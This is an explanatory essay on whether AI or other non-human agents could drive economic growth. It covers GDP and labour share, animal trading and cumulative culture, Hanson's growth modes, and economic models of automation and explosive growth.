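# Economic growth driven by non-human agents, and what it would mean for human welfare and survival

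## What would it mean for non-human agents to drive growth?

Economic growth is a sustained rise in the output of goods and services. So far, people have done most of the work, come up with the ideas, owned the farms and factories, and bought what was produced. Some economists now ask what would happen if something else, above all artificial intelligence (AI), took over these roles. Here, an *agent* is any entity whose behaviour an observer can describe as pursuing goals. Growth is *non-human-driven* if it would continue after people stopped working, inventing and deciding. Whether such growth is possible is a separate question from whether people would benefit from it.

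### Measuring output

Economists usually measure growth using gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting. For example, GDP includes the value of a loaf of bread but doesn't separately add the flour that the baker bought to make it. GDP grew out of work done during the Great Depression, when US officials lacked a comprehensive measure of the economy. The economist Simon Kuznets produced the first national income estimates for them, covering 1929 to 1932.

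The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) describes three ways to calculate GDP: adding up what buyers spend, what everyone earns, or the value each industry adds. In principle the three totals agree, because every dollar spent on output is a dollar someone else earns. So if machines one day produce everything, their output will still generate income, and much of the dispute is about who or what would receive it.

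Growth figures normally use *real* GDP, which strips out price changes. If a bakery sells the same hundred loaves at twice the price, its nominal output doubles but its real output stays the same. GDP per person divides the total by the population. The UN Statistics Division's *Institutional units and sectors, economic territory and residence*, a draft chapter of the 2025 world standard for national accounts, defines population as the natural persons resident in a country. A million new robots would therefore raise GDP without adding to the population, and GDP per person could soar even if residents contributed little to the output and received little of it.

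### What goes in, and who gets paid

A bakery uses four kinds of input. *Labour* is the hours its bakers work. *Capital* is anything made in order to produce other things, such as the oven. A *fixed factor* is an input whose supply nobody can increase, such as the land the bakery stands on, the only corner plot opposite the station. *Ideas* are inputs such as the recipe, which a thousand bakeries can follow at once, although only one can use the oven.

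An input's earnings depend on its *marginal product*, the extra output from one more unit of it. Suppose a fourth baker would add 30 loaves a day, and each loaf brings in $4 after the cost of flour. The owner gains by hiring at any wage under $120 a day, and competition from other bakeries pushes the wage up towards that figure. How tiring the work is, or how badly people need bread, affects the wage only by changing what the fourth baker adds.

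A plot on a busy corner earns *rent* because customers walk past, and the plot would still be there if it paid its owner nothing. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) uses the word for any return beyond what is needed to get an activity going, which includes a monopolist's extra profit. The paper's candidates for the fixed factors of an AI economy include radio spectrum, satellite orbits and the rare earth deposits used in computing hardware, though some of these only look fixed, since prospectors may find more ore.

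The *labour share* is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. If the bakery has $1,000 a day left after paying for flour and the staff take home $600 of it, the share is 60%. A standard formula, which Korinek and Lockwood also use, ties the pieces together:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the general level of productivity. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. The marginal product of labour is (1−α) × Y/L. If each of the L workers earns that amount, the total wage bill is (1−α) × Y, so labour's share of output is 1−α, or about two-thirds with the usual α of about a third. Adding machines raises the wage, because it raises Y/L, but it doesn't change labour's share.

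That comfortable result rests on an assumption about the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input replaces another. For a maker of cheap biscuits, margarine readily replaces butter, so the elasticity is above 1. For delivery vans and drivers it is below 1, since a second van is of little use to a lone driver. The formula above sets it at exactly 1. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to workers and the elasticity is above 1, firms raise the number of machines per worker by more than 10%, so machines take a larger part of the total bill and the labour share falls. If the elasticity is below 1, firms raise the number by less than 10%, and the labour share rises because workers are now scarce relative to machines. Much of the argument over AI and wages is about whether the elasticity is above or below 1, and whether it would stay there once machines could do nearly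 everything.

The US labour share fell from 63.9% at the start of 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures cited in Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). BLS's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) reports that the share in the third quarter was 1.6% below its level a year before. The decline began long before anyone could buy an AI agent, so AI can't be the only cause. Total pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If the share drops from 64% to 53% while output doubles, total pay rises by about two-thirds.

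### Four roles that can come apart

People work, invent, own things and decide what to do with them, and consume. These four roles usually go together, but they can be separated. A plough horse worked but filled none of the other roles. A retired shareholder owns and consumes without working.

Companies are the most instructive case because they aren't human and already fill one of the roles. The UN Statistics Division's standard defines an economic unit as anything that can own assets, take on debts, make decisions and sign contracts in its own right, which includes corporations as well as households. But shareholders ultimately control corporations, and corporations do no final consumption, because the standard reserves that term for satisfying human wants. If the law let an AI system own a data centre, the system could count as an owner under these rules, but not as a consumer. Statisticians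 would record its new chips as investment and its electricity as a business cost.

Until recently, economists mostly studied AI as a tool that a firm adds to production, like a forklift. Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that this view is becoming outdated, because someone using an AI agent gives it a goal and leaves the steps to the software, whereas someone using a tool chooses each step. Their example, taken from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, is an instruction to start with $100,000 and make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The person who gives that instruction still owns the money, but the software decides what to stock, whom to pay and when to cut prices.

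Hadfield and Koh also consider AI agents that do research without a human scientist, and agents with legal personhood that hold assets in their own name, which a court could seize. Consumption is harder to hand over to machines. An AI shopper can choose someone's groceries, but the person still eats them. Machines would consume in the economic sense only if output went to their own upkeep, expansion or goals without ultimately serving a person.

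"The machines take over the economy" can mean quite different things. *Transformative AI* is AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work, including physical work. If it arrives, machines could produce nearly everything while people remain the main consumers, which Korinek and Lockwood call Stage 1. This could be very pleasant or very unequal, depending on who owns the machines. In Stage 2, AI systems also absorb a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. The extreme case is a *machine-only economy*, with no human workers or customers.

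Stage 2 can happen while people still own everything on paper. In one route that Korinek and Lockwood describe, a handful of human owners become so rich that they run out of things to buy, and they reinvest nearly all of their returns in more AI. This matters for public finance because a tax on what people buy reaches most of the output in Stage 1 but a shrinking share of it in Stage 2.

### Agents and objects

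Stage 2 has no obvious place in economics textbooks, because they treat people as having wants and machines as objects. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek 2018), a set of slides for a conference of economists, compares how economists describe the two. They call spending on people consumption and spending on machines investment. People supply labour, and machines supply capital services. Economists represent human behaviour as preferences and machine behaviour as technology.

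Economists have a sensible reason for the habit. A firm buys a lathe because somebody will eventually want what it makes. The oil and spare parts the lathe needs are costs of serving that human purpose, and economists leave nothing out of their analysis by treating them that way.

Korinek proposes describing humans and machines in the same terms. Both are entities that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, supply services to production, behave as if they had preferences, and grow or shrink in number. A worker's lunch and a robot's new battery both count as upkeep. This approach makes it possible to ask how much of total output goes to each kind of entity and what determines the split, a question the textbook division had ruled out. Korinek then builds a model in which an economy of machines alone can sustain itself.

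None of this requires the machines to be conscious. The Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a plain-language account of Korinek's work, requires an intelligent agent to act autonomously, sense its surroundings and other agents, be able to act on those surroundings, and have goals. A thermostat comes close to meeting these requirements, which suggests that agency is a matter of degree. Korinek gives a computer virus as an example of something that absorbs resources without any inner life, since it uses processor time and electricity to copy itself.

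If AI systems were conscious and could enjoy what they consumed, output that went to them might be good for someone. This is a moral question, separate from how much is left for people. Korinek and Lockwood give their AI entity no weight in social welfare, an ethical assumption that a reader may reject.

A more practical objection is that real AI systems may not behave enough like agents for the symmetry to be useful. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which language models chose much as textbook agents would, weighing outcomes by their probability, and other work that disputes whether the models have stable preferences at all. They conclude that swapping "human" for "AI" in existing economic models is not enough. Developers cannot be sure which objectives their systems have acquired in training, and small departures from human behaviour can grow large when many agents trade with one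 another. These problems are more a reason to doubt precise predictions from a symmetric model than a reason to go back to treating the software as equipment, like a forklift.

### When GDP rises and people are worse off

Statisticians have never claimed that GDP tracks human welfare. The UN Statistics Division's *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, another draft chapter of the 2025 standard, explicitly rejects the idea and gives the example of a severe winter with an influenza epidemic. People buy more heating and medicine, so GDP rises, but they feel worse off than the year before (though better off than if they had gone without the heating). Kroese's *GDP in the Future* (2024) notes that $100 counts the same whether it is spent on concert tickets or litigation. GDP excludes unpaid cooking and child care.

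GDP also counts a firm's purchase of a new machine to replace a worn-out one, because that purchase is investment, according to BEA's handbook. An economy can thus raise its GDP by spending more and more on replacing machines.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a simple economy with a fixed supply of electricity, where output can take the form of goods for people or new machines. Every machine wears out after one period, so maintaining a stock of H machines requires H units of output each period, and people get the rest. For illustration, let total output be 20 times the square root of H.

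| Machines | Total output (GDP) | Spent on replacing machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 225 | 300 | 225 | 75 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

Up to 100 machines, each additional machine adds more output than it costs to replace. Beyond 100, each one adds less than its replacement cost, but it still adds some output, so GDP keeps rising. From the top row to the bottom row, GDP doubles and human consumption falls to zero.

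If firms could see exactly how each machine's software divides output, the outcome would be the top row, because the market price of machines that overproduce machines would fall. Ely and Szentes prove that in their model even a slight lack of transparency makes the bottom row the only stable outcome. The proof depends on machines copying their software, with small errors, into the machines they build.

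One remedy is to subtract the wear and tear on capital, as *net domestic product* does. In the table, net product would be 100, 75 and 0, which makes the problem obvious. The 2008 edition of the world standard, which the UN Statistics Division quotes, already acknowledged that domestic product should in theory be a net figure. At present the correction is moderate. Kroese puts net product 10–20% below GDP in the average country, and in the United States the capital used up in 2023 was 16.7% of gross domestic income, according to BEA's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2024).

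Net product can also stay high while people get less. Suppose the economy in the top row puts 150 units of output into machines instead of 100, with 100 replacing old machines and 50 adding to the stock. GDP is still 200 and net product is still 100, because additions to the stock count as output, but people get 50 instead of 100. A period later, with 150 machines, GDP rises to about 245 and net product falls only to about 95. In an ordinary economy this is saving, because people consume less now to consume more later. If the extra machines only ever build machines, people never get the extra consumption, yet net product stays above zero as long as the stock grows, even if people get nothing. Household consumption would show the loss immediately. It is best broken down by income group, because the average can hold steady while most households get less.

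## Has any species other than humans produced economic growth?

No species other than humans is known to have produced economic growth. Many animals do things that would count as economic activity if people did them. For example, bees store food, and beavers build dams, which are a form of capital. But their output doesn't keep rising. A beaver today builds much the same dam as its distant ancestors did.

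The oldest explanation for why animals have no economies is that they don't trade. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that "nobody ever saw a dog make a fair and deliberate exchange" of bones with another dog. He argued that barter lets one person farm while another hunts, leaving both with more. If animals are held back because they can't trade, an animal that learned to trade should get at least part of the way to an economy.

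### Monkeys with a budget

In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) describe giving money to captive tufted capuchins, South American monkeys whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 40 million years ago. The money was identical aluminium discs an inch wide. A monkey entered a testing chamber alone, found 12 discs on a tray, and spent them one at a time by handing each one to one of two experimenters, who offered different foods.

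The experimenters then halved the price of apples, so that a disc bought two pieces instead of one. They also cut each monkey's budget to nine or ten discs, just about enough to buy its old mix of foods, so that any change in what it bought would come from the new price and not from being richer. Two of the three monkeys in this test spent a larger share of their discs on apples, one going from 47% to 69% and the other from 42% to 64%. The third spent about half its discs on apples before and after. Chen and colleagues allow that it may always spend half its budget on apples, or that it may not have noticed the price change.

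Five monkeys then faced a series of gambles. When they could choose between one piece of apple for certain and an even chance of one or two pieces, they took the gamble, which was the better option, in 87% of trades. They also made a mistake that people make in experiments. Two experimenters offered the same even chance of one or two pieces, but one showed a single piece and sometimes added another, while the other showed two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys chose the first experimenter 71% of the time, even though the payoffs were identical. They seemed to dislike losing a piece they had already seen.

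This falls short of an economy. The experimenters supplied the discs, set the prices and brought the food. The monkeys spent the discs they were given, but they made nothing to sell and never traded with one another. Earlier experiments with levers had found that rats and pigeons also respond to prices, so sensitivity to prices is probably too common among animals to explain why only humans have had growth.

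### What a chimpanzee will give up

Monkeys can part with discs easily because they can't eat them, but barter normally means giving up something useful. In *Chimpanzee Autarky*, Brosnan, Grady and colleagues (2008) tested whether chimpanzees would do this. Ten of their 14 subjects lived at a centre in Texas and had done few cognitive tests. The other four, in Georgia, had done many, and three of them had received language training since infancy. An experimenter gave each chimpanzee a supply of one food, then held up a piece of another and offered to swap it for a piece of the chimpanzee's food.

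| Food in hand | Food on offer | How often they chose the offered food in a free choice | How much of the food in hand they traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot (Texas) | Grape | 90% | 93% |
| Cucumber (Texas) | Grape | 83% | 52% |
| Apple (Texas) | Grape | 79% | 2% |
| Cucumber (Georgia) | M&M | 100% | 96% |
| Cucumber (Georgia) | Sweet potato | 100% | 68% |
| Sweet potato (Georgia) | M&M | 100% | 63% |

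The chimpanzees understood how trading worked. They hardly ever gave up a better food for a worse one, and they traded nearly all of their least favourite food for their favourite. But when the gain was smaller, they often ate the food they had, especially apples, instead of trading it. The two groups behaved alike despite their very different upbringings.

Brosnan and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is the risk of being cheated. A chimpanzee that hands over an apple may get nothing back, and the risk is less worth taking as the apple gets more valuable and the gain from trading gets smaller. The human experimenters always kept their side of the trade, but another chimpanzee might not. The other explanation is ownership. Chimpanzees tend to respect what another animal is holding, but they have no comparable norm to protect food that it has put down. A chimpanzee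 with surplus nuts would have to carry all of them until it met another with spare fruit, so it couldn't store goods for trade and probably couldn't specialize in gathering nuts. The experiment is consistent with the ownership explanation but doesn't test it directly. Self-control may matter as well, since a chimpanzee can eat the food it is holding instead of trading it.

Apes return favours. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* (2023) reports experiments in which apes gave food to partners who had consistently given them food, and withheld it from partners who had not. Without that history, they showed no particular interest in feeding others. Wild and captive chimpanzees also trade grooming and support, which cannot be stolen as goods can, but spontaneous exchange of goods between chimpanzees is almost unknown.

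### The temple monkeys of Uluwatu

Without any training from scientists, wild long-tailed macaques at the Uluwatu temple in Bali steal tourists' belongings and trade them back for food. For *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*, Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021) filmed the macaques, which numbered 333 in five neighbouring groups, on 273 days. A typical robber snatches a pair of glasses, moves a short distance away and waits until a member of the temple staff offers fruit, an egg or a cracker that it will accept.

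The older monkeys know what things are worth to people. Humans tried to buy back 98.7% of stolen phones, cameras and wallets but only 8.4% of empty containers. When researchers put a high-value and a medium-value object on a tray, five adults took the high-value one in 70 of 80 trials, while five juveniles did so in 45 of 80, which is not clearly better than chance. Adults also held out for more food when they had something valuable. The trade takes years to learn. Juveniles succeeded in 39% of attempted thefts and adults in 69%.

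Leca and colleagues suggest that the macaques' robbing and bartering may be the first known token economy that free-ranging animals maintain as a culture, and that it has probably been passed down through generations for at least 30 years. They also describe it as specific to Uluwatu, although *Cohort dominance rank and “robbing and bartering” among subadult male long-tailed macaques* (2022) lists reports of it from elsewhere in Bali.

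This exchange looks more like ransom than trade. When a phone goes back to its owner for an egg, there is still one phone and one egg, and the only net change is who has the egg. People made the phone, want it back and supply the egg. The exchange would stop the same day if the tourists and temple staff left, so it is very far from growth driven by non-humans.

### Skills that build on skills

If chimpanzees overcame all of this and became excellent traders, their output would rise at first, because each could concentrate on what it did best. It would then level off, because specialisation gets more out of the skills a group already has, and little is left to gain once each member has the right job. Output keeps rising only if some individuals keep finding better methods and the next generation starts from those methods, so that A in the previous section's production formula keeps increasing.

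In *To Infinity and Beyond!*, a critical survey of growth theory, Naudé (2026) explains how the economist Paul Romer built this into a model. In his model, the flow of new ideas depends on how many people are searching, how productive they are, and how large a stock of ideas they inherit. For example, suppose an animal can work out ten foraging tricks in a lifetime. If every newborn starts from nothing, the species will never have more than ten tricks. If the young instead learn the existing tricks by watching, and each generation adds one, the species will have 110 after a hundred more generations.

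The second pattern is *cumulative culture*, in which skills build on earlier skills until they exceed what any individual could invent alone. Nobody who started with no knowledge of physics could work out how to split the atom in one lifetime, but a person can learn how from others. Many researchers see cumulative culture as the main reason for humanity's unusual success.

Researchers disagree about whether other animals can do any of this. According to the *zone of latent solutions* hypothesis, apes cannot copy know-how that they could not invent themselves. Wild chimpanzees in some places crack nuts with stones, for example, and on this view each one more or less reinvents the technique, perhaps after others' behaviour has drawn its attention to nuts and stones. Two experiments published in March 2024 challenged the idea that only humans can learn from others what they could not work out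 alone.

In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a sort of vending machine at a Zambian sanctuary. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in a hole and let the drawer close. About 75 balls lay around each machine. After three months, no chimpanzee had solved it. The machines stayed in place for another eight months with less supervision, and no ball turned up inside.

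The researchers then trained one female from each group for about 20 minutes a day over eight days, while the others watched. Within two months, 14 more chimpanzees had learned the trick, all of whom had been close by for at least nine successful attempts. Chimpanzees that had seen more successes tended to learn faster, and even at the low end of the researchers' estimate, one that had seen ten would solve the machine 5.6 times as fast as one that had seen none. The task was still hard, and one chimpanzee, Renate, never succeeded despite being within a metre and a half of 406 successes.

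The bumblebee study is in some ways more surprising, because bees have such small brains. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a box with sugar water under a lid. A bee had to push a blue tab, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach the sugar. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours in total, and no bee opened one. Training a demonstrator took about two days and worked only after the experimenters put a temporary reward under the blue tab. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned the full sequence, with no reward for the first step.

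Neither experiment shows exactly what the animals copied. The chimpanzees might have learned which objects mattered and worked out the movements themselves, as van Leeuwen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also lost most of their video of the first phase in a theft at the university, so there is less evidence of how hard the chimpanzees tried. Months of failure suggest that a chimpanzee is unlikely to invent the solution, but they can't prove that none ever would.

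The larger limitation of both experiments, as evidence about growth, is that they tested only a single step. Humans designed the solution and taught it to the first animal. Some of the bees that learned it later demonstrated it to others, but only after humans trained them further. Cumulative culture requires an animal to improve on what it learned, another to learn the improved version, and so on.

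There are hints of such sequences elsewhere. Bridges and colleagues recount how a young Japanese macaque named Imo began washing sand off sweet potatoes in a stream in 1953. Within a decade, macaques were also dipping the potatoes repeatedly in seawater, perhaps for the taste, and later some dug pools where thieves wouldn't see them. In an experiment, pairs of homing pigeons found more efficient routes when researchers kept replacing one member of the pair with a newcomer. However, a single pigeon could in principle have found the final route, and the macaques' gains over several decades were modest.

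So fewer abilities seem unique to humans than once did. Other animals now seem able to copy things too hard for them to invent alone, and van Leeuwen and colleagues doubt that social learning is the main bottleneck. Humans still differ in how many improvements they make in succession, and in whether those improvements together increase output.

### Hanson's growth modes

Humans had cumulative culture for a very long time before growth was fast enough for anyone to notice. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Hanson (1998) tries to measure how slow that growth was. He describes history as a series of *growth modes*, periods in which output doubles at a steady pace, and treats the evolution of animal brains as a kind of prehistory to them.

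Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so the estimates start from population. If nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, population is a fair guide to output. Hanson used a series that the economist Brad De Long had built this way, but replaced its oldest values with newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BC. That gave 54 data points. He then fitted a combination of three exponential curves by minimizing the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so that a 10% error counts equally in ancient and modern times.

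To join two modes, with outputs x and y, he used the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The number *a* controls how suddenly the economy switches from one growth mode to the next. If *a* is 1, total output is the sum of the two modes' outputs. If it is very large, the economy follows whichever mode is bigger, and the switch is sudden. If it is close to 0, the switch is very slow. The best fit was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two modes that competed for the same land and labour, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which supported each other.

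| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed relative to the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

Hanson's fitted curve approaches a doubling of world output every six years as industry takes over completely, a pace the world has never reached. When he wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, which he attributed to the world being in the middle of a long transition.

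The mechanism he suggests is a fast-growing activity that goes unnoticed inside a slow economy. If a sector makes up 1% of output and doubles every ten years while everything else stands still, it will be as large as the rest combined after about 66 years, and from then on it will largely determine the economy's growth rate. Science may have been such a sector. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double.

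Hanson then asks what would follow from one more change of mode about as large as the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives a new doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He mentions computers that replace most human labour as one candidate for the new mode.

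### How much weight the pattern can bear

One of the three ratios compares brain size with economic output, so their similarity is less impressive than it looks. Hanson grants that brain size doesn't translate directly into world product and includes it as a reference point. Without that ratio, the forecast is still one to two weeks, but it rests on just two transitions.

The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of formula, and the data give little basis for choosing. Hanson tried a simple sum of four exponential curves, which had as many adjustable parameters as his preferred formula and fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. By the same reasoning, the sum gives a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Hanson reasonably prefers the other formula, partly because the sum needs an extra growth mode, with a 58-year doubling time,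 that is hard to identify with anything.

For the hunting era, before 10,000 BC, the curve is fitted to little more than two rough population estimates, so its smoothness is mostly an assumption. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls the evidence on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". He notes that archaeology could count against his model, for instance by confirming that human behaviour changed abruptly around 50,000 years ago, but he cites finds that suggest a more gradual change.

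In one test, Hanson fitted the model only to data up to 1900. This fit gave almost the same eventual doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. As a result, it forecast 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, when the actual figure was 37-fold.

The model does worse on the years since he wrote. His formula makes the growth rate at the midpoint of a transition the average of the old and new rates, which for 2020 works out at about 5.5% a year, or a doubling every 12 to 13 years. Naudé puts current world growth at around 2%, a doubling every 35 years, and even 3% growth would mean a doubling every 23 years. If the industrial economy really doubles every 23 years, it grows only about 40 times as fast as the farming economy did, and another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to about seven months. That would still be astonishing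 growth, but much slower than a doubling every two weeks.

The timing of the next growth mode is even less certain. If each mode lasts until world output has grown by about as much as it did under hunting or farming, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson gets 2067 or 2075 by counting the growth of the mode itself instead of that of the whole economy. Neither method is obviously right, and Overcoming Bias's forecast of "within a century or so" will be hard to refute for decades.

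The broad division into eras holds up better than the arithmetic. Naudé (2023) uses the same sequence of foragers, farmers and industrialists in *Melancholy Hues*, and describes the growth of the last 0.08% of human history as an anomaly. One can accept that growth has sped up dramatically at least twice without believing that the speed-ups follow a rule.

### The charge of human exceptionalism

A sceptic might suspect that economists find growth only among humans because they look only there. Naudé makes a broadly similar criticism of mainstream growth theory and of Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. He argues that the theory rests on a belief in human exceptionalism. It treats people as separate from nature and entitled to use it, and it assumes that human ingenuity will find a substitute for anything that runs out.

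Naudé doesn't claim that any other species has produced growth. His main complaint is about the environment, but his account of what caused human growth is relevant here. He thinks economists give too much credit to ideas and too little to coal and oil. Human energy use rose 28-fold between 1800 and 2019. Between 1990 and 2024, energy use closely tracked world GDP per person, rising about 9% for each 10% rise in GDP per person.

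The close correlation between energy use and income can't show which caused which, because richer people also buy more energy. Coal was in the ground long before people could extract it in quantity and turn its heat into motion. Doing so took pumps, metalworking and engines, all of which built on earlier techniques. Energy may well have been essential to growth, but people needed cumulative culture to make use of it.

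Klotz (2026) raises a related objection in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, arguing that people rank species by technology, which humans happen to be good at, and then conclude that humans are the most successful. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. This doesn't change the answer about growth, which depends on output, but it is a good reason not to measure a species' success by growth.

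The fact that only humans have produced economic growth does not show that only humans could. Humans had almost no growth for most of their roughly 300,000 years, so being human is clearly not enough. The account of cumulative culture requires agents that can learn what others know, improve on it often enough to matter, and pass on the result, but they need not be human, or even alive. Naudé doubts that AI will do this well enough to revive growth any time soon, but his reasons concern energy, demand and the difficulty of finding new ideas, not any special property of people.

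## Could machines replace people as the engine of growth?

An economy can turn this year's output into more machines, but producing more adult workers takes at least 20 years. A bakery, for example, can order a second oven and have it within weeks, but to add a second baker it has to find someone who already exists.

This limits growth because each extra machine adds less output when there are no extra workers to run it. If capital doubles while the workforce stays the same, the production formula in the first section, with α at a third, gives only 26% more output, but wear and tear doubles. If the economy keeps adding machines, replacing old ones eventually uses up everything it saves, and growth stops. After that, only better methods can keep raising output per person, and so far people have had to find them, so growth has depended on people as inventors as well as workers.

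AI might relax either limit. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of economists' models, distinguishes AI that automates production from AI that automates research. Machines that do production work can multiply without waiting for people to grow up. Machines that do research could also improve themselves.

### Adding machines to a fixed workforce

A small model shows what it takes for machines to lift the first limit. Hold labour, L, at 1 and let capital, K, grow:

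Y = (0.5K^r + 0.5L^r)^(1/r)

The exponent r is 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. With one unit of each, output is 1 for any value of σ.

| Capital | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5). As K grows, 0.5/K approaches zero, so output can never exceed 2. This is the case of the lone driver with a hundred vans. With 100 machines, the driver's wage has risen from 0.5 to 1.96, and labour receives 99% of output.

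At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and output is (0.5√K + 0.5)². With 100 machines, output is 5.5², or 30.25. The wage rises from 0.5 to 2.75, more than in the first case, but labour's share of output falls from 50% to 9%.

Growth depends on how much output one more machine adds. With 100 machines in place, another adds about 0.0002 at the lower elasticity and 0.275 at the higher one. At the higher elasticity, the figure never drops below 0.25, however many machines there are, so machines can keep producing output that is used to build more machines. Whether they produce enough to sustain growth depends on saving. If 5% of machines wear out each year and the economy reinvests 40% of its output, growth settles at 5% a year (0.4 × 0.25 − 0.05). If it reinvests only 20%, growth falls towards zero.

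Growiec and Prettner (2026) state in *The Economics of p(doom)* that accumulating capital can sustain growth without better technology only if the elasticity is above 1, and perhaps some way above it, depending on the model's other parameters. They expect that once AI could do every job, output growth would rise towards the pace at which the world adds computing power, historically 20–30% a year. This assumes that energy and other hardware never run short.

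In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate that machine workers could produce *explosive growth*, which they define as world output growing by more than 30% a year, even if nothing new is invented after the AI itself. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. Chips to match it would cost around $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. At that cost, growth in their model is explosive if the economy invests at least 20% of its output, as many Western countries have done.

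The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, which is also within the range of estimates, a machine worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest its entire output. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, so a tenfold gap closes in about eight years. Their figure also leaves out robot bodies and assumes software as efficient as the brain.

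### One task at a time

Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States. Values below 1 suggest that machines can't easily replace people as the engine of growth. But these estimates come from an economy whose machines could do only some of the work, so they may not apply to machines that replace workers entirely, as a self-driving van replaces its driver.

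Newer models therefore divide work into tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, treats machines and people as perfect substitutes within a task that machines can do, such as reviewing a contract. Different tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of 0.5, so sweeping the floor more often can't make up for a missing contract review. In a model like this, AI can replace labour throughout the economy by taking over one task after another, even though the elasticity between tasks stays below 1.

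Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much this could raise output. Suppose machines can't do a share f of tasks, but do the rest so cheaply that those tasks no longer limit output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1/f².

| Share of tasks left to people | Output, as a multiple of the starting level |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 |

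Once machines do 90% of tasks, ten times as many workers are available for each remaining task, which raises output tenfold. The automated tasks also no longer limit output, which raises it tenfold again.

Most of the gain comes at the end. Suppose machines take over one percentage point of tasks each year. By this formula, output grows by about 2% in the first year and 4% when half the tasks are automated, but by more than 20% when people do only a tenth of them. Slow growth in the early years of automation would therefore be weak evidence about growth in later years.

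The formula's result is too high because machine work always takes resources. If AI could do only ten times as much work on every task as people do now, full automation would raise output only tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force of 165 million.

### Machines that invent

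All of this leaves out new ideas. Models of automated research usually start from an equation like this one:

Growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−φ)

R is the amount of research, λ measures how much faster discoveries come when research increases, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. A widely used estimate of λ/φ from US data is about 0.32. At that value, a country that permanently doubles its research effort eventually raises its productivity by a total of about 25% (2^0.32 ≈ 1.25).

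But output also pays for research, which raises output, which pays for more research. We can test whether this loop fades or accelerates by doubling everything that money can buy, which in today's economy means machines and research but not workers. Doubling the machines multiplies output by 1.26, and doubling research eventually multiplies it by 1.25. Together they multiply output by 1.57, which is less than double, so each round of reinvestment raises output by a smaller proportion than the one before.

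If machines also do the workers' jobs, doubling the physical inputs doubles output, and the extra research raises it by a further 25%, to 2.5 times what it was. Because output grows by more than the inputs did, reinvesting it makes inputs grow faster in the next round, and growth speeds up. Some inputs, such as land, may still be impossible to multiply, so doubling the rest may not quite double output. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth still accelerates as long as doubling the physical inputs that money can buy raises output by more than about 60% (an exponent of 0.68, which is 1 − 0.32).

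If the first doubling of output takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. Economists call this a *singularity*. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the equations must stop applying before then. They can indicate whether growth would accelerate, but not how far it would go.

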